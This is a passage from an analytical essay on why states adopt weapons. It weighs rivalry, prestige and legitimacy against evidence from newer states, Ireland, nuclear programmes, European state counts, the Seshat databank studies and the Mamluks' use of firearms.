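This argument works less well for Soviet carriers. A defender could say that submarines and missiles were an adequate substitute, or that an alliance was in South Korea's case. That is reasonable, but it gives up the strongest version of the claim, that rivalry forces states to adopt particular weapons, and leaves only the claim that rivalry makes them respond somehow.

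The theory becomes untestable if its defenders use all of these answers freely, which is the danger Dafoe sees in explanations devised after the event. The rival theory has the same weakness if its supporters say that every state that failed to adopt was incapable of doing so.

It would be easier to separate the two views if researchers measured each state's capacity, as well as the threat it faced, before it decided whether to adopt a weapon. When a threatened state does not adopt the weapon, that is evidence against the compulsion view only if the state had the money and flexibility to do so. A poor or rigid state that adopts it anyway, as North Korea did, is evidence against the capacity view.

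The length of the delay also matters, because weapons go out of date. A navy that took forty years to copy the *Dreadnought* would have finished in 1946, after carriers had replaced battleships as the most important warships. China commissioned its first carrier in 2012 and one with electromagnetic catapults in 2025. Whether that counts as late adoption of an essential weapon depends on how long carriers can survive against modern missiles.

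## The case that states buy weapons for prestige and legitimacy

When Namibia became independent of South Africa in March 1990, soldiers of its new army marched through a crowded stadium. The army had more than a thousand soldiers and could not have stopped an invasion by South Africa, which still had about 67,000 in 1994. The sociologists Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman open *Status, Norms, and the Proliferation of Conventional Weapons* (1996) with this example. They argue that governments buy modern weapons partly because people everywhere see a modern army, like a flag, as part of what makes a country a state.

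Theories based on threat, money or organisation mostly assume that governments want a weapon for what it does in war. If Eyre and Suchman are right, a weapon can spread widely without helping any state win a war.

### Legitimacy and prestige

A government that wants legitimacy buys what other states have, so that its own people and foreign governments will accept it as a proper state. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) compares armed forces to national airlines. Sagan thinks Malawi and Nepal set up airlines because their leaders believed a modern state had to have one, even though it was not a cost-effective way to travel.

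A government that wants prestige buys weapons most others can't afford, to show its rank. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen described similar behaviour among rich people and called it conspicuous consumption.

As more states acquire air forces, a state without one looks odder, but having one brings less prestige. Lilach Gilady, a political scientist, sees a similar loss of prestige in United Nations peacekeeping. According to the Independent Institute's review of her book *The Price of Prestige* (2018), the top contributors in 1990 were Canada, Finland and Austria, and by 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda. Gilady thinks peacekeeping had become "simply too cheap" to attract middle powers. Another possible reason for the change is that the UN pays governments a flat rate per soldier, which is worth more to poor countries.

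If governments buy weapons for prestige or legitimacy, some of their purchases should be hard to explain by security needs. Governments seeking legitimacy should buy similar weapons even when their enemies are very different, and a token number should be enough. Eyre and Suchman note that many developing countries keep a single squadron of four or five advanced aircraft, too few to matter in most wars but enough to display at an air show.

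If governments buy weapons for prestige, we would expect them to choose showy weapons over plainer ones that would do the job. Eyre and Suchman's example is the F-20, a cheap and reliable American fighter designed for export, which found no buyers. They think it lacked appeal because the US Air Force did not fly it. But a government that cared only about usefulness in war might also have refused it, because an aircraft that the US Air Force flies will have spare parts and upgrades for decades.

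### Weapons purchases by newer states

Eyre and Suchman tested their theory on countries with more than about 750,000 people that became independent between 1957, when Ghana did, and the mid-1980s. These countries mostly started with small forces and had to import their weapons, which made their acquisitions easier to trace.

Eyre and Suchman counted each country's supersonic aircraft, propeller aircraft and armoured personnel carriers in 1970, 1980 and 1990. They assumed that supersonic aircraft had great symbolic value and that the other two had little. To measure a country's exposure to shared ideas about statehood, they counted the international governmental organisations it belonged to. They measured danger by the share of years since independence that the country had spent at war and by its number of neighbours. They also recorded income per head, alignment with the Soviet Union, and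 whether a military officer led the country. They used a regression to estimate how the number of weapons varied with each of these factors, holding the others constant.

They found no statistically significant results for 1970, when most of the 38 countries still had forces much like those the colonial powers had left behind. The table shows the significant results for 1980 and 1990.

| Influence | Supersonic aircraft | Armoured personnel carriers | Propeller aircraft |
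|---|---|---|---|
| More years at war | More in both years | More in both years | More in both years |
| More memberships of international organisations | More in both years | More in both years | More in 1990 only |
| Alignment with the Soviet Union | More in both years | More in both years | Fewer in 1980 only |
| Higher income per head | More in 1990 only | More in 1990 only | None |
| More neighbours | None | None | None |
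| Military leader | None | None | None |

Experience of war was the most consistent influence and usually the strongest. This supports the mildest version of the compulsion claim, that rivalry encourages adoption, although the measure of war experience also includes civil wars. Superpower alignment mattered too. In 1980, countries aligned with the Soviet Union had on average about 12 more supersonic aircraft and 100 more personnel carriers than other countries, and in 1990 they had about 25 more aircraft and 90 more carriers.

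The link between membership of international organisations and weapons holdings appeared in five of the six comparisons, and again when Eyre and Suchman examined 138 countries in 1980. They had expected this link for supersonic aircraft but had predicted that security needs would mainly explain holdings of plainer weapons. By 1990, however, countries with more memberships had more of all three types.

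Eyre and Suchman acknowledge that this result could count against their theory, but they prefer to conclude that the plainer weapons are also symbols, at least for new states. This is possible, since a column of armoured vehicles looks impressive in a parade. But if any weapon can be a symbol, comparing showy weapons with plain ones no longer tests the theory.

More seriously, the regressions include income per head but not population. Suppose two countries have the same income per head, but one has 5 million people and the other 50 million. Each buys one supersonic jet per million people, so they have 5 and 50 jets. If the larger country also has more diplomats and belongs to 60 organisations instead of 40, each extra membership will appear to bring 2.25 more jets (45 ÷ 20), even though membership has no effect.

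Eyre and Suchman recognise a similar risk, that important states may both join more organisations and buy more weapons. They reduced this risk by studying newer states and leaving out the very smallest, but their criteria still allow countries as different in size as Togo and Nigeria. They call their support for the theory "modest" and "tentative", which is fair. In *The very model of the major modern military*, Eyre (1997) later studied main battle tanks and ways of organising forces, such as having an independent air force, and reached a similar conclusion with more confidence.

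### Aircraft carriers and other expensive weapons

Gilady's book is more about prestige than legitimacy. According to the University of Toronto's summary, she treats some military spending as a Veblen good, which buyers want more of as its price rises, even when cheaper substitutes are available.

Aircraft carriers are one of her examples. A carrier is vulnerable without a group of other large ships to protect it, and few navies have such a group. Its fighters often cost more and can do less than those that fly from land. Navies commonly estimate that they need about three carriers to keep one always ready, so a country with only one will often have none available.

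Thailand's only carrier, the *Chakri Naruebet*, is the usual example of a weapon bought for prestige. It entered service in 1997, just as a financial crisis hit the country. Business Insider India reports that it mostly stayed in port for lack of money and that Thailand later withdrew its jets. StrategyPage (2015) reports that it was by then going to sea for training about one day a month. But it was one of the smallest and cheapest carriers in use, and it helped with disaster relief after the 2004 tsunami and the floods of 2010–11. If a lack of money kept the ship in port, its inactivity is weak evidence of why the government ordered it.

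Eyre and Suchman make a similar mistake about Argentina's aircraft carrier. They take Argentina's reluctance to use it in the Falklands War of 1982 as a sign that the ship was mainly a symbol, but the carrier went to sea and prepared to attack the British fleet. It withdrew for a good military reason, after a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*.

Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Boys and Their Toys*, looked for evidence that states bought weapons for prestige in arms imports between 1965 and 1999. They expected states to do so when others gave them less recognition than their strength deserved. They ranked states each year by military power and by how central they were in the network of alliances, then subtracted the second rank from the first. A state that ranked 20th in power but 60th in alliances would have a gap of −40. They also calculated the share of each state's arms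 imports made up of "status symbol" weapons, which they defined as large ships, combat aircraft, tanks and air defence systems.

States with too little recognition for their strength did import a larger share of these weapons. Among those states, the share was highest under personalist dictators, whom no party or group of officers could restrain. The difference between personalist dictators and other leaders almost disappeared in states whose recognition matched or exceeded their strength.

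This improves on Eyre and Suchman's method because it predicts which states should want prestige most. But a strong state with few allies may also have to fight alone, and would then need tanks, submarines and air defences. Johnson and Shreve reduce this problem by accounting for the strength of a state's allies and the threats to its territory. Even so, some of the purchases they treat as status symbols are hard to tell apart from ordinary preparations for war. Their argument is more convincing for purchases that made little military sense, such as Indonesia's tanks, which were unsuited to the terrain of its islands.

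### Ireland's conventional army

From 1919 to 1921 the Irish Republican Army fought a guerrilla war against Britain and helped bring the British government to negotiate. Britain remained the most likely invader for much of the next two decades, and Ireland could not have matched the British army in open battle. Yet the new state built a small conventional army on the British model.

Theo Farrell, a scholar of war and strategy, argues in *"The Model Army"* (1997) that this imitation made Ireland weaker. In his account, Irish officers shared the belief, common among professional soldiers, that a real army is a regular one and that a proper state gives up guerrilla methods. The army they built was very weak by the 1930s. Ireland then spent about £1.5 million a year on defence, but only about 5 per cent of it, or £75,000, on weapons and similar stores, according to North Strand Bombing's *The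 Irish Army During the Emergency*. The Irish Story's *The Irish Defence Forces in the 1930s* describes an understrength force scattered over nearly thirty barracks and posts, which ministers hesitated to close because local economies depended on them.

Ireland also had practical reasons to follow the British model. The army's first war, in 1922–23, was against former comrades in the IRA who rejected the treaty with Britain. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes in a review of a history of the Defence Forces that Britain supplied the army steadily and that the army was much better than its opponents at conventional war. Whelan (2006) describes the useful skills that former British soldiers brought to it. The army had just won a war using the British model, and the government had reason to avoid training more people in the guerrilla methods its opponents had used.

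This explains the choice made in 1922 better than it explains why Ireland kept to it. Poverty can explain why the army was small, but a poor country facing a much stronger one had good reason to plan for the cheaper kind of war it already knew how to fight. Farrell's account of professional beliefs explains why Ireland did not, although the effect of those beliefs is hard to separate from the effect of the government's fear of armed men it did not control.

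### Three reasons to build nuclear weapons

Sagan compares three explanations for why states build nuclear weapons. In the *security model*, states build the bomb because a rival has it or threatens them in some other way. Nuclear weapons do so much for a state's security that this explanation may seem sufficient without prestige. In the *domestic politics model*, scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb for their own purposes. In the *norms model*, leaders build it or give it up because of what that choice symbolizes about their country.

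South Africa began research on nuclear explosives in 1971, and its prime minister approved building them in 1974, before Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. President F. W. de Klerk later said the country had built six bombs to deter a Soviet threat, especially after the Cubans arrived. The first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver, which suggests that it was not designed for war. Sagan thinks the nuclear and mining industries wanted explosives for use in mining and also wanted recognition from foreign scientists. In September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs. His government later burned the programme's records, probably because it feared who would govern next.

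France is Sagan's main example of a state that sought nuclear weapons for prestige. It started secret weapons research in 1954 and funded a prototype in 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced it to withdraw from Egypt. The usual account is that the crisis convinced French leaders they needed a bomb, but Britain already had nuclear weapons and had to withdraw too. A French plan of 1951 promoted nuclear power so that in ten years France would "still be an important country". Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959, told a strategist that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

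Sagan adds that West Germany, Italy, Sweden and four other European countries faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build the bomb. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, Italy's peace treaty barred it from having them, and Sweden worked on a bomb for years before giving up. The dates are better evidence, although they rule out only Suez as the cause, not a general fear of the Soviet Union.

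By the 1990s the prestige of nuclear weapons had partly reversed. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 of them when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The share of Ukrainians who wanted to keep an arsenal rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Yet parliament voted in 1994 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most members from having nuclear weapons, and the last of the weapons left the country in 1996. Sagan argues that because of the treaty, keeping them would have associated Ukraine with North Korea and Iraq, rather than with the great powers as it would have in the 1960s.

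Ukraine also had reasons besides the treaty to give up its nuclear weapons. Western governments offered it money and threatened economic penalties. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the weapons usable. Sagan replies that the treaty made the threats more credible and the payments easier to accept. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 have since shown that the danger to Ukraine was real, so Ukraine was not simply a secure state giving up weapons it did not need.

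Sagan accepts that security best explains most decisions to build nuclear weapons, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan. His evidence shows that states can reach the same decision for different reasons, and that facing a threat does not prove that a state acted because of it.

### How to tell the motives apart

Prestige can improve a state's security. A display that only a strong state can afford is believable evidence of strength, so it may deter an enemy or attract an ally. Pakistan wanted the American F-104 fighter, which an American ambassador called "extremely costly, hard to fly, and prone to accidents". According to Johnson and Shreve, the sale helped to cement Pakistan's alliance with the United States, which may have been worth more than the aircraft. But display can also create enemies, as Germany's fleet did with Britain before 1914.

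Copying a successful army can also be sensible when nobody knows why it wins. Suppose it has ten unusual practices, and only three help it win. A government that copies five at random has a one in twelve chance of getting all three (21 of the 252 possible sets of five). Copying all ten guarantees getting them, along with seven useless practices. An observer might conclude that the government only wanted to look modern. This argument is strongest for new states with no experience of war, and weaker for Ireland.

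Comparing early and late buyers of a weapon could separate these motives. Research on civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935 found that a city's characteristics predicted early reform but not late reform. If weapons follow the same pattern, the first buyers should be the states in most danger, and later buyers should be those with the most contact with other armed forces. One source of such contact is the US Army's staff college, which teaches officers from some fifty to sixty countries a year. Researchers would also have to account for falling prices, which let poorer and safer states buy later.

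Price changes offer another way to test whether states buy weapons for prestige. When a weapon becomes cheap and common, a government that wants it for war should buy more, while one that wants it for prestige should lose interest. Small attack drones are a useful case because they are cheap, plentiful and unimpressive in a parade. A state that neglected them while buying a few large aircraft was plausibly buying for prestige, if the drones would have worked against its enemies.

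A government preparing for war should pay for ammunition, spare parts and training, while one that wants weapons for display can spend less on all three. Comparing showy and plain weapons within one country would help to rule out a general shortage of money as the reason for poor upkeep. Secret weapons bring little prestige, so South Africa's hidden nuclear bombs fit a security or domestic political motive better than a wish for admiration.

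### What imitation says about competition

Waltz and the sociologists both expect armies to look alike, so resemblance alone cannot show that competition selected the most effective weapons. But Waltz's theory predicts the closest resemblance among states that threaten each other, while the sociologists expect safe states to copy as well. The spread of the Prussian general staff fits Waltz's theory, since Britain and the United States, which were relatively safe, set up general staffs only in the early 1900s, decades after the main continental powers. The tiny jet squadrons of the Cold War fit the sociologists' explanation that states copy for legitimacy.

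Most of the evidence for symbolic buying comes from after 1945, when conquest was rare. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory that fashion has more influence over which technologies spread when military competition is weak. Eyre and Suchman's results therefore give little reason to doubt that the Ottomans copied the wagon fort for military reasons, after it had nearly defeated them. But the results strengthen Dafoe's case for requiring evidence beyond the fact that a weapon spread.

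Prestige buying also gives a rough measure of how much pressure military competition puts on states. Under severe competition, states that spend on display should lose to states that spend on fighting capability. Governments that have kept a parade squadron or an idle carrier for decades without losing anything as a result evidently had considerable freedom in choosing what to buy.

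## Whether states that fell behind were destroyed

Rivalry forces rulers to adopt a useful weapon only if those who neglect it suffer badly, and if this happens often and clearly enough for others to learn from it. J. C. Sharman, a Cambridge scholar who denies that early modern Europeans had a general military lead, thinks these conditions were rarely met.

### Sharman's case against selection

In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman objects to the idea that competition improves armies as natural selection improves organisms. Natural selection requires many deaths, but states with mediocre armies usually survived. Armies could still improve if rulers learned why winners had won, but this was hard to tell because the result of a battle also depends on numbers, food, weather, allies and luck. Rulers also did not always look for a military explanation. In a review of the book, the historian Kaveh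 Yazdani (2021) quotes Sharman's remark that people in all regions tended to credit "divine providence and supernatural interventions".

Battle results can give a misleading picture of a weapon's value. Suppose a new gun raises an army's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50 to 60 per cent, a valuable improvement. Over ten battles, the army still has a 37 per cent chance of winning five or fewer, and an observer could easily conclude that the gun was useless. If the gun raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent, the chance of winning five or fewer would be about 0.2 per cent.

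Sharman's point about unclear lessons is therefore much stronger for small improvements than for large ones. Rulers could also learn something about weapons without going to war, by firing a cannon at a wall or a musket at a breastplate.

Sharman adds that opponents who imitated European armies often became easier to conquer, while those who fought irregularly gave Europeans the most lasting trouble. His examples include the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central state and still used bows in the early nineteenth century, yet remained unconquered. Abián Cubillo (2022), in *Una visión global sobre la Revolución Militar*, replies that the Mapuche had also taken up horses and firearms within a few decades of meeting the Spanish, and that Sharman himself treats this as central to their survival. Because they adopted the weapons without the organisation, their case is evidence against any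 theory that the two must spread together, but it is consistent with the claim that rivalry spreads weapons.

The comparison between imitators and irregular fighters is also biased. A ruler needed money and territory to build a European-style army, and Europeans most wanted to defeat rulers who had both. Imitators might therefore have lost more often even if imitation helped them.

### How Europeans expanded

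Sharman argued in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that European expeditions overseas lacked the features of the military revolution in Europe. The expeditions were tiny and almost never used the massed musketeers and pikemen of European battlefields. Adventurers and trading companies, rather than royal armies, carried out most of them.

Sharman attributes much of the European conquest in the Americas to disease and local allies. Francisco Pizarro set out against the Incas with only about 170 men, according to the New York Journal of Books. In Africa and Asia, Europeans deferred to local rulers and mostly gained only small coastal settlements. Portugal and the Habsburgs did send large armies to North Africa, but they spent huge amounts of men and money there and gained very little. Peter Gordon, who reviewed the book for the *Asian Review of Books*, finds little of this history new but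 thinks Sharman connects it compellingly.

Abián Cubillo mainly objects that Sharman has narrowed the theory he attacks. Parker's thesis also covers forts, ships and finance, and it describes a long process that had its full effect outside Europe only in the late eighteenth century. On this reading, some of Sharman's examples support Parker's thesis. The Portuguese lost Fort Jesus at Mombasa to the Omanis in 1698, but a few dozen Portuguese and some local soldiers had held it for almost two years against a far larger army. Bastioned forts were supposed to make that kind of defence possible. The Incas and Aztecs had no steel and no cavalry, so Europeans did have better weapons there, even if gunpowder mattered little. Ships that could dominate distant seas were also an expensive military technology.

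India is the hardest case for Sharman, because the British conquered a large, rich and well-armed region there before industrialisation gave them new weapons. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, an otherwise favourable review, says he fails to explain the conquest properly. Sharman emphasises the internal weakness of the Mughal Empire, and Abián Cubillo agrees that this deserves more weight than older accounts gave it.

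Yazdani thinks the British did have an advantage, in finance and at sea. After winning the battle of Plassey in 1757, the East India Company took control of Bengal's taxes and could also borrow from wealthy Indian bankers. It came to have more revenue than any other power in India. Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, the rulers of Mysore, tried to build an ocean-going navy but could not match the British one, which Yazdani considers a key reason for their defeat. If he is right, Mysore had plenty of muskets but was destroyed because it fell behind in revenue and warships.

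After this exchange, Sharman's argument looks strong for the years before about 1750 but weak afterwards. Yazdani also fairly objects that rulers who believed in providence could still compare guns. The Ottomans of the 1440s, for example, presumably prayed for victory but still chained their carts together in battle.

### Counting the states of Europe

The most famous evidence that states perished in large numbers comes from Europe, where Charles Tilly counted about five hundred independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. First Things' *State-formation* repeats the figures as five hundred and "twenty-something", while Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* says the number fell to thirty. In a later book, Tilly put the starting figure at two hundred.

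Most of the disagreement is about the Holy Roman Empire, where free cities, abbeys and minor princes owed some obedience to the emperor and in practice often ran their own affairs. The choice of what to count makes an enormous difference to the apparent death rate:

| Count | Period | Number of states | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilly's earlier count | 1500–1900 | 500 to 25 | 0.75% |
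| Tilly's later count | 1500–1918 | 200 to 25 | 0.5% |
| Abramson's maps | 1490–1790 | 263 to 215 | 0.07% |

These figures are net of the new states that formed as old ones vanished, so the true death rate was higher, but many states disappeared through marriage, inheritance or purchase. Even if the annual death rate of holdouts were one percentage point higher than that of adopters, conquest would take centuries to spread a weapon, so none of these counts suggests that elimination could have done it alone. Artillery fortresses and musket drill were already old by 1790, and the last row shows that most of the fall came after that date, when Napoleon and then the unifiers of Germany and Italy eliminated the small states.

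### Did war favour large states?

The maps used for the last row come from *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson, 2016). Abramson traced the borders of every state from 1100 to 1790, counting a territory as a state if no foreign power occupied it, it could levy taxes, and it did not share a ruler with another territory.

The median European state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290, smaller than modern Malta, in 1790. It should have grown if warfare had eliminated small states. The average area did grow, from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that increase.

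Abramson then estimated how a state's size affected its risk of disappearing at any given time, and found that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. He found no sign that this pattern changed during the military revolution.

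Abramson's explanation is that rich states could buy soldiers, even if they were small. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, whereas a French army of the 1450s might number 14,000. Small states clustered in the rich belt of towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, while large ones formed in the poorer regions around it. To test whether towns caused this fragmentation, Abramson used long-term changes in how well the climate suited wheat, which affected how many townspeople an area could feed. Doubling the urban population in a square of 10,000 square kilometres added about 0.4 to 0.8 of a state.

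Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, use mostly the same maps as Abramson but reach a different conclusion. They object that he never connected his borders to wars. They matched the borders to 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790, and classed a land gain as war-related only if the state gaining the land and the state losing it had fought on opposite sides during or just before the transfer. This rule misses land that a weak state surrendered under threat, so it probably understates the effect of war.

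Another measure of state size is the probability that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490, equivalent to eleven states of equal size, to 0.23 in 1790, equivalent to about four. This measure gives little weight to tiny states, whereas Abramson's median gives each of them as much weight as Russia. Both descriptions are accurate, because much of Europe's land came under a few large powers while many very small states survived in the middle of the continent.

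States gained much of their territory through war. Those that had spent at least a quarter of their time at war were much larger than the others, and a state that had already gained land in war tended to gain more in the next one. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by fighting. The Habsburgs first grew by marriage and later took a great deal of land from the Ottomans. France gained slightly more land in peace than in war.

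The results on survival partly reconcile the two studies. War by itself was only weakly associated with the death of states. However, small states died more often than large ones in wartime, while large states died more often in peacetime, partly because dynasties merged. Abramson's finding that small states lasted longer combines wartime and peacetime.

Cederman and colleagues find "little support" for a process driven exclusively by conquest and absorption, and one of their results is fragile. When they compared each state only with itself over time, past gains in war no longer clearly predicted further gains, although the pattern held when they compared pairs of states. The larger problem for the compulsion view is that neither study has data on which states had which weapons, and a state's size is not a reliable guide to how modern its military was. Mantua was small and had modern forts,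 and seventeenth-century Russia, which was enormous, hired foreign officers to teach its infantry. A small state absorbed by a large neighbour may have lost because it had fewer soldiers, not because its military was outdated.

### Which states died after 1816

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Princeton University Press's summary of her 2007 book, *State Death*. Her earlier article counted 50 deaths, most of them violent, among 202 states, according to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a weak source because it is a set of anonymous study notes.

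That is a high death rate, so Sharman's claim that few states died is hard to extend to the nineteenth century. But Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that the most vulnerable states were buffers, which lay between two rivals. Each rival feared that the other would seize the country in between, and so had a reason to seize it first. Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided among themselves by 1795, is an earlier example of how little a state's own merits may matter in such a position. Fazal also reports only a weak link between a state's power and its survival.

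In the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, Austria and its ally Hanover still used muzzle-loaders, while Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that a soldier could reload lying down. The Hanoverians won their one battle, at Langensalza on 27 June, but larger Prussian forces surrounded them and they surrendered two days later. Prussia annexed Hanover, which lay between its eastern and western provinces. Austria lost far more heavily, at Königgrätz, but gave up only Venetia and then began converting its rifles to breech-loaders. Location and size decided which of the two states survived to adopt the weapon both had neglected.

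### Ten thousand years of weapons

*War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013) was the first major attempt by Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, and his colleagues to find the effects of military competition over much longer periods. Their simulation divided Africa and Eurasia into squares and began in 1500 BC with a small independent community in each farming square. Cavalry and other military technologies spread outwards from the edge of the Eurasian steppe. Communities fought their neighbours, and the winners annexed the losers and sometimes imposed their own institutions on them. Over three thousand years, large states appeared roughly where and when they did in history, and the model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the historical record. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16 per cent.

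This makes it likely that warfare played some part in where empires formed. The simulation cannot show that states were destroyed because they lacked a weapon, since its programmers made a rule that losers were annexed. Even in the simulation, weapons spread from square to square by contact, while institutions spread by conquest.

The later studies use the Seshat databank, in which researchers and historians record the features of past societies. In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues recorded whether 373 societies in 35 areas of the world used each of 46 items, such as iron weapons, crossbows, chain mail and fortifications. They combined these records into a score for each area in each century and examined what predicted the score.

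Comparing scores at a single date would not help much, since large states might have good weapons because weapons made them large or because large states could afford them. A lagged regression uses the order of events to separate the two. In simplified form:

M(t) = a + b × M(t − 1) + g × X(t − 1) + error

M(t) is an area's weapons score in one century, M(t − 1) is its score a century earlier, and X is a possible cause, also measured a century earlier. The earlier score is included because areas with good weapons usually keep them. The main number of interest is g, which measures how X relates to later weapons among areas with the same earlier score. If areas had the same weapons in 1000 but those with larger states usually had better weapons by 1100, g would be positive for state size.

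World population, already having iron and cavalry, closeness to the Silk Roads between China and the Mediterranean, and speaking a language related to that of a well-armed society all helped to predict later weapons. Farm productivity had a smaller and less certain effect. With language and past weapons scores left out, the other four factors still explained 72 per cent of the variation. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government did not help to predict later weapons.

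The results favour emulation over elimination because trade routes and shared languages spread knowledge, although conquerors also use trade routes. The weapons of nearby areas had no additional explanatory power once the other factors were included. But the 35 areas were scattered across the globe and most "neighbours" were too far apart to fight, so this seems to be only weak evidence against the theory that a neighbour's army forces states to adopt new technology.

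Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) examined the opposite direction of influence by testing 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* concludes that the main causes were productive farming and military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. Together with the 2021 result, this suggests that better weapons tended to come before larger and more complex states.

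The study contains no record of defeats, so it does not show whether states that refused the weapons were destroyed. Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*, which illustrates the study's data, explains that military technology is a proxy for the intensity of conflict. The data could look the same if horsemen conquered villages that had no horses, if frightened villages united under one ruler for protection, or if cavalry allowed a king to control more land.

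A time step of a century also hides whether a society adopted a technology or was taken over by a better-armed one, which is the distinction that matters most here. The Safavids lost to Ottoman guns in 1514 and soon acquired their own. Had the Ottomans annexed Iran instead, the area would still have had guns in 1600, and the databank would show the same rise. In the 2021 paper, Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating the two cases to future work.

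The records are also disputed. Historians often do not know whether a society used a given weapon, and a lack of evidence may mean either that the society did not have it or that the evidence has not survived. A 2019 study of religion based on Seshat treated missing records as proof that a belief was absent, and its authors retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that this decision had produced the main result. The 2021 weapons study handles gaps more carefully. It fills in missing values for the possible causes with several plausible estimates and does not fill in missing values for weapons. *The two types of society* largely reproduced earlier findings on social complexity with a different statistical method, but it used the same databank, as do six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity listed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, so errors in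 Seshat would affect most of this research.

### Where falling behind was most dangerous

Ancient China probably came closest to what the compulsion view describes. Between 230 and 221 BC, the state of Qin conquered all six of its major rivals. Wei fell in 225 BC even though it had been among the first to reform its government and army.

The penalty for falling behind was milder in early modern Europe. War took land from many states and destroyed some small ones, but scores of tiny German states survived the period in which siege guns and bastions spread. Large states in Asia and most of Africa had little to fear from Europeans before about 1750. The main threat to them came from other Asian and African powers, such as the Ottomans, who destroyed the Mamluk state in 1516–17. The penalty was severe in the Americas, but disease killed so many people that nobody can say how much steel and horses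 contributed.

The pressure was much greater in Africa between about 1880 and 1914, when European powers took almost the whole continent. Only Ethiopia and Liberia stayed independent. Ethiopia had bought large numbers of modern rifles and beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Liberia had a weak army, but its ties to the United States protected it. Rifles were not always enough, though. Samori Touré, who ruled an empire in West Africa, had his smiths copy French repeating rifles, but the French still captured him in 1898.

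Since 1945, conquest has rarely destroyed states. Fazal attributes this largely to a new norm against conquest. Cederman and colleagues also point to nationalism, which makes foreign rule harder to sustain and breaks up empires. Their measure of concentration in Europe fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed, about its level in the early seventeenth century. States can still lose territory, as Ukraine has. But when Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in August 1990 and annexed it, a coalition led by the United States restored the country within seven months, so Kuwait survived despite its weak army.

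## Whether the Mamluks refused firearms

The Mamluk sultanate, which ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 until the Ottomans conquered it in 1516–17, is the most famous example of a state that supposedly perished because its soldiers would not use guns. The word *mamluk* means "owned", and the men who ran the state had arrived as slaves. Dealers bought them as boys north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus. According to *The Training of the Mamluk Faris* (Rabie 2005), the sultan sent new purchases to barracks in the Cairo citadel and housed them by race or place of origin. They spent years learning to ride, shoot a bow from the saddle, and fight with lance, sword and mace. The sultan then freed them, and the most successful became generals, governors or sultans themselves. Their sons were born free and usually could not join this elite.

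### Ayalon's argument

The Israeli historian David Ayalon gave the classic account of the Mamluks' downfall in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956). A mamluk's rank rested on his skill as a mounted archer, and nobody could load an early handgun on horseback. To use one, he would have had to join the infantry, whom he looked down on. The sultans therefore gave handguns to black slaves, foreigners and the sons of mamluks, and the army never came to respect the gun. The Ottomans had no such difficulty with firearms and used them to defeat the Mamluks.

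Ayalon argued that the Mamluk elite knew what guns could do but kept them at the margins of its army because it would have lost its position if they had become central. He did not think the Mamluks were backward or ignorant. He found firm evidence of their cannon from the 1360s, about sixty years before the first Ottoman guns he considered authentic, though other historians accept a date of 1378 for the first Ottoman cannon, which would reduce the gap to about a decade. By his account, cannon later became one of the most common weapons in the kingdom, and the Mamluks understood the importance of firearms from about 1450. He also weighed other obstacles to adoption against the soldiers' hostility to guns.

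If Ayalon is right, the Mamluks are strong evidence for the view that states that refuse new weapons are destroyed by their rivals. His book influenced John Keegan and other military historians, and Crow (2009) still attributes the Mamluks' reluctance to pride in traditional warfare in *Introduction of firearms to the land of Aladdin*.

### Cannon that the chroniclers missed

The British historian Robert Irwin challenged Ayalon in a chapter of *The Mamluks in Egyptian and Syrian politics and society* (2004), edited by Winter and Levanoni. One of his best arguments concerns the Mamluks' war of 1465 to 1472 against Shah Siwar, a rebellious prince in Anatolia whom the Ottomans secretly supported. Ayalon found no mention of Mamluk artillery in this war and took this as a sign of indifference, but he had relied heavily on Ibn Iyas, a civilian who lived in Cairo.

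Ibn Aja, a military judge, travelled with the Mamluk army and was close to its commander. He describes how the Mamluks waited for their guns to catch up before attacking. He says they bombarded the town of Ayntab for nine days until it surrendered, then stored their gunpowder there. At Adana they knocked down a tower with cannon and had to send for more powder. Shah Siwar had two cannon, which the Mamluks captured and used against his last fortress.

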